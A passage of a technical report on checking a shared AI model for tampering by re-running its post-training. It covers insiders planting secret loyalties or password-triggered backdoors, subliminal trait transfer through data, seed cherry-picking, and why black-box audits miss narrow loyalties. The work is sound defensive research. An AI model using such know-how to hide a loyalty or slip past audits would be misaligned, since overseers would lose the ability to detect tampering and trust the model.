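A model can influence a student model by judging its training data, even if it writes none of that data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote number lists, and a second copy, told to love a certain animal, picked the best and worst list for each prompt. Training on these choices raised the first model's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect. However, the researchers made the signal unusually clean by subtracting a neutral judge's scores before each choice.

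In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's unaltered scores as rewards. The judge's preference for a particular animal transferred to the student in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small, and the student's stated choices often did not change. A mid-sized effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

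### Synthetic data in a re-run

A re-run starts from the same base model as the original. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, as they do if the first party hands over data written by a model trained from that base. For example, an insider might give an early post-trained version of the first party's model a secret loyalty, and the first party might then use that version to write a million coding answers. Readers and filters might find nothing wrong with the answers, but both the original model and the re-run could still acquire the loyalty from them. The two models would then agree, and the check would appear to show no tampering.

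The second party should therefore refuse answers, labels and scores from any model that shares the base. In a recipe like DeepSeek-V4's, this rules out reusing the specialist models. Forethought advises developers to be especially careful with data they generate midway through training, and to add it only after tracking and vetting its origin.

The second party's teacher and judges should also come from a different family than the first party's, since a shared outside teacher could put the same trait into both models. The second party's teacher will sometimes be weaker as a result, because the best one available may be the project's own previous model. Its quirks will also appear as differences between the models, which the partners may have to investigate, but they will not conceal anything.

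If remaking some of the data is impractical, the second party can screen it instead. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that takes preference data and recovers prompts that reflect the hidden trait. It detected traits in preference pairs that one model had selected, and those pairs also influenced four unrelated models. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the second party could also train small adapters on the inherited data, because a trait that hardly shows after full training may be obvious in an adapter. The evidence for this comes from simple preferences such as a favourite animal, and the second party would still have to ask the adapter the right questions.

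### Fixing the seed before training

Sharing data is not the only way to spoil the check. Someone who trains many times can keep the run that suits them and report it as the only one. If 1% of honest runs happen to lean towards a particular government, for example, the chance of finding at least one such run in *n* attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This comes to 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. At the prices in the previous section, repeating Olmo 3's preference optimisation 100 times would cost only about $165,000. The selected model would contain no poison, and nobody would find anything wrong in its data or code. The second party could cheat in the same way by running several re-runs and reporting the one that best supports its government's view.

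Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose deriving the seed from the data. Their method relies on a hash function, which computes a checksum in such a way that nobody can work back from the short code to the file. The seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins codes end to end, and *r* is a number that the trainer picks. The seed then sets the order of the examples. A trainer who alters one example gets a completely different order, so it is very hard to find a false data set that would account for the same series of checkpoints.

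Choi and colleagues included the number *r* so that developers could run several experiments on the same data, but its 32 bits also let a developer choose among about 4.3 billion seeds. The members of a joint project can close this loophole by choosing *r* together. Each member picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, everybody reveals their numbers, and the hash of all the numbers combined becomes *r*. One honest member is enough to make the result unpredictable. A member who disliked the outcome could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a breach.

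The draw has to come after the first party has fixed its data. Otherwise an insider who knew *r* could keep making trivial edits to the data, such as changing a comma, until they produced a convenient seed. Crashes also need a rule, and the simplest is to derive a numbered list of seeds from the draw, use them in order and record every run that anyone starts.

When models write the training data, the partners should fix both the seed used to generate the data and the seed used in training. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number lists had much more influence on subliminal learning than the seed used to train on them.

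Reinforcement learning fits this scheme less well. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to it, because the model's answers do not exist before training. The parties can still derive a seed from the prompts, graders and starting weights, which are available in advance. They then need evidence that the run used that seed, which requires replaying some of its recorded steps.

### The order of sealed commitments

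A party can commit to a file without revealing it by publishing the file's hash. When the party later reveals the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A short secret needs a long random string attached before hashing, because otherwise someone could find it by hashing every possibility. For large data sets, Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree, which lets the owner reveal one part and keep the rest hidden.

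The order of these steps matters as much as the seals themselves:

1. Before the original post-training, the first party seals the base model, data, code, graders and settings. The members then draw the seed.
2. The first party trains, and seals each saved checkpoint and the finished model. The model that goes into service must match this last seal.
3. The second party seals its plan, including the level of independence, the number of re-runs, the tests and the rule for deciding whether a difference matters.
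4. The first party hands over the ingredients that the plan calls for, and the second party checks them against the seals.
5. The second party makes and seals its own ingredients, and the members draw new seeds.
6. The second party trains, and seals every model that results, including the failures.
7. Both parties open their models and compare them.

Sealing the original model before the re-run stops an insider from replacing it with a clean copy when the check begins. Sealing the tests stops the second party from choosing them after seeing the results. Keeping the tests secret also stops the first party from preparing its model for them.

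If the partners think of a re-run only after post-training has finished, they can still seal the finished model and follow the later steps. They can no longer set the original seed in advance, so they should search the cluster's records for other runs that the first party might have discarded.

A seal, like a signature, cannot show that a file is clean. Choi and colleagues' wider set of tests does not detect small edits to the weights or a small number of added examples that insert a backdoor, which is one reason to do a re-run.

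### Separating the staff

An insider who can influence both teams could defeat even a specification-only re-run. So nobody who worked on the original post-training should make data, write code or run machines for the second party. Ideally the teams would also answer to different governments. The shortage of experienced engineers may make that hard to arrange.

Some contact between the two parties is unavoidable, since written recipes leave things out. If the second party's training becomes unstable, it will want to ask how the first party solved the problem. Each answer adds to what the two runs share, so the second party should ask in writing through a third member, which keeps a record. It should treat any file or code that comes with the answer as part of the shared recipe.

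The people who make the second party's data should not know which tests will follow, and graders should not know which model wrote each answer. Forethought recommends restricting knowledge of data filters and, if necessary, of audits, because an attacker who can practise against them may learn to evade them. In a re-run, knowledge of the second party's filters and tests should be restricted for the same reason.

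AI assistants count as staff when deciding whether the two teams are independent. If both teams use the same model to write examples or grade answers, that model influences both training runs, even if the teams are formally separate.

### Access to the base weights

The second party needs the base model to do a re-run, but the base model is also the most valuable thing a thief could take. The computing to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 base model cost about $2.7 million at the rental price in the previous section, and a frontier model costs far more. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 64 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Since a base model has had no safety training, a thief could also post-train it for almost any purpose.

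Choi and colleagues leave the protection of confidential material largely to future work, but they outline one arrangement. The full weights and data would exist only on an air-gapped cluster (one not connected to outside networks) that both parties trust, and the parties would exchange only hashes outside it. A re-run would need a much larger site than a spot check, with perhaps several hundred processors for some weeks at Olmo 3's scale.

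The site also needs strict control over what leaves. Test scores, hashes and an agreed sample of answers take up very little space, so a limit of 100 megabytes a day would be enough for them. At that rate, smuggling out a 64-gigabyte file would take 640 days, though guards would still have to search people for storage devices. Administrators from a third member could run the machines, so that neither party could copy the other's files or interfere with its training.

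The extra risk of theft from sharing the base model's weights depends on who already has them. In a project whose members all build on one shared base model, several teams may already hold a copy, and the partners can choose the second party from among them. No new organisation then receives the weights, but there are fewer staff to choose from who had no part in the original model. If only the first party has the weights, the partners have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of undetected tampering.

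## How much honest re-runs differ

If the second party changes only the seed, its model should behave much like the original. The two models will refuse nearly the same requests, but their refusal rates can differ by several percentage points, and in one measured case differed by more than ten. *Ordinary variance* is the difference between untampered runs that comes from seeds, hardware and small permitted choices. Researchers have measured it fairly well in small models after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and less well after reinforcement learning. There are hardly any figures for re-runs with new data.

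### Equal scores can hide different answers

Two models can earn the same score while getting different questions right. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. Some tasks were far less stable, such as COPA, a reasoning task on which the standard deviation was 12.8 points and pairs of models disagreed on about a third of the questions.

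According to Chang and colleagues, McCoy and others reported in 2020 that models trained with different seeds generalise differently to text unlike their training data, even when their ordinary test scores are close. A second party therefore has to compare answers to individual prompts as well as overall scores.

The error bar usually printed beside a benchmark score reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, so it is little help in estimating how much honest re-runs differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with new seeds and found that the scores varied about twice as much as expected from that error bar.

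### Refusals in 150 small models

The most detailed evidence on how honest re-runs differ comes from 150 models that Chang and colleagues post-trained. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection with 25 sets of pretraining data and three base models for each set, pretrained with different seeds. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the training examples. Any two of the resulting models therefore share a base model, share only their pretraining data, or share neither.

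Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. These prompts wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get around a model's refusals. A judging model called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a model's failure rate on a prompt was the percentage of its 20 answers that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues compared two models by the correlation between their lists of failure rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

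Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 points, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. The researchers corrected for this noise with a method that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

*r* is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*. A model's reliability ρ estimates how well its failure rates would correlate with those from a fresh set of 20 answers by the same model. To estimate ρ, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves of ten and calculated the correlation *h* between the halves. The second formula converts *h* from ten answers to twenty. If *h* is 0.894, the reliability is 0.944, which is typical of these models. In one group of models that shared a base,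 the measured correlation averaged 0.930, and dividing by 0.944 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.985. Because the reliabilities are estimates, the corrected correlation for a very similar pair can be slightly above 1.

A second party can shrink the correction by collecting more answers. With 80 answers per prompt, the same model's reliability would rise to about 0.985. Collecting answers took little compute in this experiment, since each model took about 30 GPU-hours to train and less than 2 to test.

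| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that also work reliably on the other model | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A reliable jailbreak is a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time. An attack template is reusable wording into which an attacker can insert any harmful request, and a lead is the difference in success rate between two templates.

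The first row describes a new-seed re-run. In all 25 data sets, sharing a base model made much more difference than sharing pretraining data. The result also held for requests other than jailbreaks. In the data set the researchers studied most closely, models with the same base correlated at 0.990 on plainly harmful requests and at 0.988 on harmless ones that a model might refuse by mistake.

The first party has to hand over the base model itself, because the pretraining seed would not be enough to recreate it. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on their own hardware. Models post-trained from the original base model and the two repeats correlated with one another at only 0.844. Tiny differences in computer arithmetic had grown over the long pretraining run until the base models differed almost as much as if they had used new seeds.

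### What still changes with the seed

If one model failed 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their failure rates would still correlate at 1, so the overall failure rate needs a separate comparison. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in that rate to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular base model and 19% to the post-training seed. Only the seed's share applies when a second party re-runs the post-training, because both parties start from the same base model. Combined with the paper's other figures, that share implies a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across re-runs, so two re-runs would be within about 3 points of each other roughly two-thirds of the time.

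The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared base, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only pretraining data. Most of the changes were probably between templates with similar success rates. As the table shows, a lead of 10 to 20 points rarely reversed between models with the same base, and a lead above 20 points reversed only 0.05% of the time. Each template's success rate was also measured on just 5 to 24 prompts.

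The 75% figure for reliable jailbreaks understates how similar the models are. A prompt with a true failure rate of 90% would produce at least 18 failures in 20 answers only 68% of the time, so even two identical models would disagree on some prompts near that cutoff. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, the other model from the same base failed on them 99.4% as often as the first.

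Some of the agreement comes from the prompts, because strong jailbreaks work on most models and weak ones on few, which raises the correlation between any two models. A correlation of 0.811 can therefore overstate how similar two models are. When the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between pairs with and without a shared base widened from 0.210 to 0.525.

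The judging model, WildGuard, also made many mistakes. The average failure rate was 53% by its labels, but 28% after a correction based on human labels. Models with a shared base write very similar answers, so WildGuard could make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their agreement. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 for models with the same base and 0.479 for the others, compared with 0.773 and 0.570 using WildGuard's labels. These figures are uncorrected and based on three answers per prompt, so they cannot be compared with 0.984, but the correlation is still higher for models with the same base.

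The experiment leaves out several things a frontier re-run would include. The models had a billion parameters or fewer, and none went through reinforcement learning. The seed changed only the order of the examples. Every model learned from the same ready-made preference pairs. In many recipes, the model being trained writes the answers used in the pairs, so a small difference after fine-tuning would change the data for the next stage.

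### One team repeats another's post-training

Before making their 150 models, Chang and colleagues tested their methods by repeating the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They used Ai2's published data and code, as a second party would, and decided in advance how close the result had to be. The correlation with Ai2's model could be at most 0.05 below the correlation between their own two re-runs, and refusal rates had to be within 3 points of Ai2's on each of seven sets of prompts.

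The first attempt matched Ai2's refusal rates on all seven sets, but its uncorrected correlation with Ai2's model was only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between the two re-runs. Comparing the weights showed that the correlation was lower because Ai2 had started its post-training from a different checkpoint than the base model named in its documentation. Nothing suggests tampering, but this was a departure from the declared recipe that the overall refusal rates did not reveal.

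Such a mistake may be detectable from the models' answers alone. In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues correctly matched every model to the one other model, among 75 candidates, that shared its base. With only 50 random prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. But all of those models had the same post-training recipe, so it is unclear how well the method would work after a re-run with new data.

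The re-run from the correct checkpoint with Ai2's seeds had a corrected correlation of 0.990 with Ai2's model, but one refusal rate missed its target. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, the new model refused 5.2 points less often than Ai2's. The other re-run, which used new seeds, refused 5.6 points less often than the first re-run and 10.8 points less often than Ai2's model.

The researchers planned to stop if a rate missed its target. When one did, they went ahead with the main experiment before finding the cause, reasoning that the miss was smaller than the difference between results from their own two seeds. A joint project's staff would be tempted to do the same, with more at stake.

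The follow-up supported their explanation. When they started from Ai2's fine-tuned model and used Ai2's seed for preference optimisation, their refusal rate was within 1.0 point of Ai2's on every set. When they changed only that seed, the rates moved by as much as 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the prompts. The 3-point limit had been too strict for this recipe. A second party should base its limits on *reference runs*, which are re-runs, believed to be honest, that it makes to measure ordinary variance.

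Hardware adds less variation. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models again with the same base models and seeds, changing only how they spread the work across processors. The weights came out different, but the corrected correlation was 0.9999 and no refusal rate moved by more than 2.23 points. Tests with fewer questions can look less stable. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) retrained four AI agents with the same seeds and processors, and one agent's success rate fell by 4.7 points, or three tasks in 64.

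### Harmfulness, politics and cognitive biases

Refusal rates can vary more when post-training weakens a model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models that could already follow instructions on ordinary questions and answers, with anything about safety removed. They repeated each run with five seeds and gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. These runs eroded safety training done by another developer, so refusal rates might vary less with a recipe that includes its own safety examples.

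Political leanings matter especially to a project shared by several governments. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three base models on survey questions with answers typical of either Democrats or Republicans. They varied the mix of Democratic and Republican answers in eleven steps and tried five sequences of training stages, each with three seeds. Their score is the share of a model's partisan answers that match the Democratic majority. The table gives the typical standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points.

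| Training stages, in order | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning, preference optimisation | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimisation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

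Adding preference optimisation straight after fine-tuning reduced the variation in all three models. Adding reinforcement learning instead increased it in two of them, perhaps because different seeds lead a model to write different answers and so earn different rewards. It would be hard to apply one model's figure to another, since the sequence of stages in the last row gave the smallest variation for Qwen and the largest for OLMo.

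At the largest of these values, the difference between two honest re-runs would have a standard deviation of almost 11 points. If the second party looked only at this score, it could easily miss an insider's 5-point shift in the model's politics. However, the training data consisted entirely of opinion questions, and a general post-training recipe might produce less variation.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. They tested re-runs of OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds for each model. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were strong with one seed and almost absent with another.

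The researchers then averaged each model's three re-runs and compared the result with the original developers' released model. The 32 bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, much lower than Chang and colleagues' 0.984, but the seed is only part of the reason. Itzhak and colleagues trained adapters, whereas the original developers had trained all the weights, and for T5 they used only 350,000 of the original 15 million examples. They also did not correct for noise. A second party that saved money by training adapters or using less data might find that its model was too unlike the original for the comparison to be useful.

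### Repeated reinforcement learning

When developers repeat reinforcement learning with new seeds, average benchmark scores are usually close. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) ran GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, three times on models of two sizes. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% on another set of mathematics tests. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to find the right place to click on a computer screen. Three runs of its best model, all from the same checkpoint, stayed within 0.9 points of each other on each of three tests, even though the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on.

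The averages conceal larger changes in individual tests. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the three runs ranged from 24.2% to 26.5% on problems from one mathematics competition. The choice of measure can even reverse the order of the runs, as in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026):

| GRPO run | Problems solved with 1 attempt | Problems solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
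| Seed 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| Seed 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

Of the three runs, the one that did worst with one attempt did best with 256. A checker who saw only the results with 256 attempts might suspect that somebody had sabotaged the other two runs.

Behaviour that the reward does not directly control may vary more. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on the reasoning it wrote down. Three runs that rewarded only accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each a statistically significant result against that run's own controls, so honest runs of the same recipe produced significant effects in opposite directions. The difference between runs was larger than the difference between rewarding accuracy and rewarding faithful reasoning. A second party that sees such a reversal should make more reference runs before accusing anyone.

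Three runs are too few to measure variation well. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. These experiments also used much smaller models and shorter training than a frontier developer would. A second party would most like to have a counterpart to Chang and colleagues' 0.984 for a model after reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments provides one.

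### New data and different teams

The smallest change to the training data is a fresh sample from the same source. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned five models on documents drawn with different seeds from one large pool. The models showed the behaviour under study at rates between 82% and 86%. Each rate came from only 200 to 245 answers, so sampling error could account for all of that spread. This is encouraging for a second party that can draw again from a trusted pool, but a new-data re-run also changes the source of the data.

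Itzhak and colleagues came closer to that situation by swapping data between their two base models. The swapped models grouped by base model more than by fine-tuning data, as did versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two public data sets. But the grouping was loose, since the average distance between two swapped models' detailed bias scores was only about 7% smaller when the models shared a base than when they didn't. Different data can therefore still change behaviour considerably when the base is the same.

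*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that also handles images, did so 97% of the time, which is consistent with Meta having built the second from a related language model. Across many models, agreement was higher between those with the same developer or the same architecture. Such models don't necessarily share base weights, so the result is only a rough guide to what a second party should expect.

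A more direct test would compare Tülu 3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Different teams post-trained these models from the same Llama 3.1 base with different data, although they did not follow a common specification. None of the studies discussed here compares the two prompt by prompt.

A joint project can produce some of the missing figures. Two groups of writers and raters could prepare separate data from the same specification, and the second party could post-train a model on each dataset. The difference between the two models would show how much honest new data changes behaviour. Preparing the data twice would be expensive, but the training could use a smaller model from the same family.

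### Expected similarity at each level of independence

The table applies the evidence to the three levels of independence and adds an exact repeat of the seed for comparison. "No data" means none of the studies above gives a usable figure. Most values come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so partners working on a larger model should use them for planning and then measure their own.

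| Measure | Same seed | New seed | New data | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of refusals on jailbreaks (corrected correlation) | 0.9999 | 0.984 | No data | No data |
| Overall refusal rate | Within about 2 points | Often within 3 points, but 9 to 11 apart in extreme cases | No data | No data |
| Political leaning | No data | Standard deviation of 1 to 8 points | No data | No data |
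| Cognitive biases | No data | Slightly more variable than knowledge scores | Loose resemblance, with no figure for a typical pair | No data |
| Average mathematics score after reinforcement learning | No data | Within about 1 point | No data | No data |
| Pattern of refusals after reinforcement learning | No data | No data | No data | No data |

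## Comparing how the models behave

Giving the original model and its re-run the same prompts works well for exposing a slant that affects many answers. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million is far harder to find, and having a second model only partly solves that problem.

### Running the test

A test can reveal only the behaviours that its prompts bring out. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the standard benchmarks, so these cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. The second party should use a large random sample of real requests and add prompts on subjects where a hidden loyalty could matter, such as public contracts, elections and disputes between member states. It should test in every language the members use, and hold back some prompts of each kind to confirm what it finds with the others.

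Both models answer under identical conditions, with the same standing instructions, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words). One answer per prompt isn't enough, because the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If two identical models each comply half the time on each of 1,000 prompts, then even with 20 answers per prompt, their measured compliance rates will differ by at least 35 percentage points on about 40 prompts. On a retest of those 40 with fresh answers, the rates would differ that much again on only one or two, so the second party should retest before it investigates any gap.

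Next, someone removes the model names, shuffles the answers and passes them to graders, who can be people or another language model. A grader who knows which answers came from the original model, and expects it to be biased, may find bias that isn't there. Graders can still sometimes recognize a model by its habits, such as frequent use of tables. If a language model does the grading, people should also regrade a sample, in case it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

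The second party compares the two models' overall rates and then their rates on each prompt. The noise-corrected correlation from the previous section summarises how closely the per-prompt rates agree, but someone should also read the answers to the prompts where the rates differ most.

### Why averages can miss tampering

An insider might make the model recommend one country's suppliers only when a request concerns port cranes. If 5 of 1,000 test prompts mention port cranes, and the original always recommends that country on them while the re-run never does, the overall rate moves by half a percentage point. Refusal rates often differ by 3 points between honest re-runs, so a shift that small would go unnoticed. The prompt-by-prompt comparison would show the original recommending that country in 20 of 20 answers, and the re-run in none, on each of five prompts that obviously share a subject.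 Shifts can also cancel out in the average, as when a model treats a country too favorably on half the prompts and too harshly on the other half.

Simplifying the answers before comparing them can hide just as much. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard test that checks only whether a model would begin its answer with yes or no showed almost no change. But when both models wrote freely, the edited one often drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics and described entertainers as political figures.

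### Comparing next-word probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software then picks one. The second party can feed both models the same text and compare these probabilities at every position, because both models inherit their vocabulary from the shared base. This is much more informative than comparing the words picked. If an insider had raised the chance of a particular recommendation from 50% to 55%, the second party could see the change at once in the probabilities but could not detect it from 20 answers.

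KL divergence reduces each pair of lists to one number:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

*P*(*w*) is the original model's probability for the word *w*, *Q*(*w*) is the re-run's, and log is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. As an example, imagine that only two words can follow "The contract should go to", the company names Alder and Birch. The original gives them 90% and 10%, and the re-run gives them 50% each:

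$$0.9\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

With the models the other way round, the answer is 0.51, so anyone who reports a KL divergence should state which model came first.

An observer who knows both models' probabilities and accepts a false alarm rate of α needs, on average, at least log(1/α) / KL observations to tell that the output comes from the altered model. At a 5% false alarm rate, log(1/α) is about 3, so the Alder example takes about eight observations. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to design an audit.

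Harris and colleagues considered a company that charges by the word and secretly trains its model to be long-winded. Their auditor knew the company's motive but did not have its altered model, so it trained a long-winded model of its own and checked whether the company's answers fitted that model better than the advertised one. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the auditor needed between 4 and 7 answers on average, compared with about 2 for an auditor that had the company's actual model. It raised false alarms at most 6% of the time. A second party that suspects a particular slant could also train a model with that slant to compare against. However, the experiment used only one prompt. It also assumed that an honest company would serve exactly the advertised model, whereas an honest re-run always produces a slightly different one.

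That difference rules out any test for exact equality. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. These probabilities fluctuated slightly even when nobody had changed the model, so the researchers averaged ten readings. Comparing the averages could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Honest re-runs go through thousands of different steps, so such a test would flag them all. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that raises an alarm only if the scores for some behaviour differ by more than a chosen amount, which the second party could base on its reference runs.

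Averages can mislead here too. If two models agree exactly on 999 words in 1,000 and differ on the remaining word as in the Alder example, their average KL divergence is below 0.0004. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a narrow loyalty left a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.006. Audits that only questioned the model missed the loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. By the formula above, an observer with both sets of probabilities could in theory notice a divergence of 0.006 within about 500 words, but would learn only that the models differ, as honest re-runs also do. The second party should therefore examine the positions where the divergence is highest and check whether its reference runs diverge in the same places.

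### How many prompts a rare trigger needs

If a behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of *n* prompts triggers the behaviour, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it appears on fewer than about 3/*n* of prompts. After 3,000 clean prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. To rule out a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million, the tester needs about three million clean prompts.

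Generating that many answers is feasible. Chang and colleagues collected 64,240 answers from each of their small models in under 2 GPU-hours, so three million would take under 100 GPU-hours. A large model that writes long answers would need far more, but grading is the harder problem. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms alongside about three correct flags. The re-run helps because the second party can set aside prompts where the grader flags both models.

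The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. It also counts distinct prompts, so collecting 20 answers to one prompt doesn't help if that prompt lacks the trigger. If the trigger is a password, random sampling is very unlikely to find it. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, and ordinary requests would practically never contain the right one, but the attacker can type it at any time.

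*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for enormous samples. The method estimates the probability that each query in a modest test set will produce the unwanted answer, even if that answer never appears during the test. It then extrapolates how high the largest of these probabilities would be across many more queries. This can work if the rare dangerous prompts resemble the worst ones in the test set. That assumption fails if a password triggers the behaviour, since prompts without the password may give no sign of it.

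### Telling two near-identical models apart

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. In each of six rounds, the first team made two models that did about equally well on ordinary tests, and gave one of them a hidden flaw. The second team had to work out which model had the flaw and what the flaw was. The first two rounds used image classifiers and the other four language models.

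| Round | Hidden flaw | What gave it away | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels any picture with a red triangle as a truck | Tiny changes to the pixels (82% correct) | Raised the score to 100% |
| 2 | No training against doctored images | Tiny changes to the pixels (100% correct) | None |
| 3 | Secret instructions and private user data | Prompts that made the model write out its hidden text | None |
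| 4 | Offers cures for incurable diseases | Happy endings in stories about cancer, though the auditors never identified the flaw | Needed |
| 5 | Promotes Tide, a detergent brand | Invented companies with Tide in their names, and promotions set off by emojis | Needed |
| 6 | No knowledge of Harry Potter | The probabilities each model gave to book titles | Strong hint needed |

In the first round, the altered classifiers were about as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pictures, with an average difference of 0.4 percentage points. The successful method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then compares how much worse each model performs. Guessing would be right half the time. The hint that raised the score to 100% showed that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks. Even with the hint, the method did not recover the red triangle.

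Other methods did worse. Tracing which pixels influenced each decision identified the altered model in 11 of 15 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Adding random noise to the pictures was right 58% of the time, and another method scored 43%.

The auditors found few equivalents for language models, partly because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. They had their clearest success in the third round, where the flaw was in text that the first team had added to the model's prompt. An insider who tampers with training leaves no such text to extract. In the fourth round, the auditors saw immediately that only one model had an adapter attached, but this was an accident of how the first team had made that model and did not reveal what it had learned. In the fifth, they learned from the model's attention patterns (which words it draws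 on as it writes) that emojis could set off promotions of Tide, but they found little else of use in its internal workings. Targeted questions also helped, but the auditors needed hints to know what to ask.

These language model rounds produced accounts of what the auditors noticed, but no success rates. The second party has one advantage over those auditors, because it made one of the two models and so knows which one to suspect. On the other hand, the first team made the contest's two models as alike as it could, while a re-run may differ from the original in many harmless ways.

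### Swapping the names of possible beneficiaries

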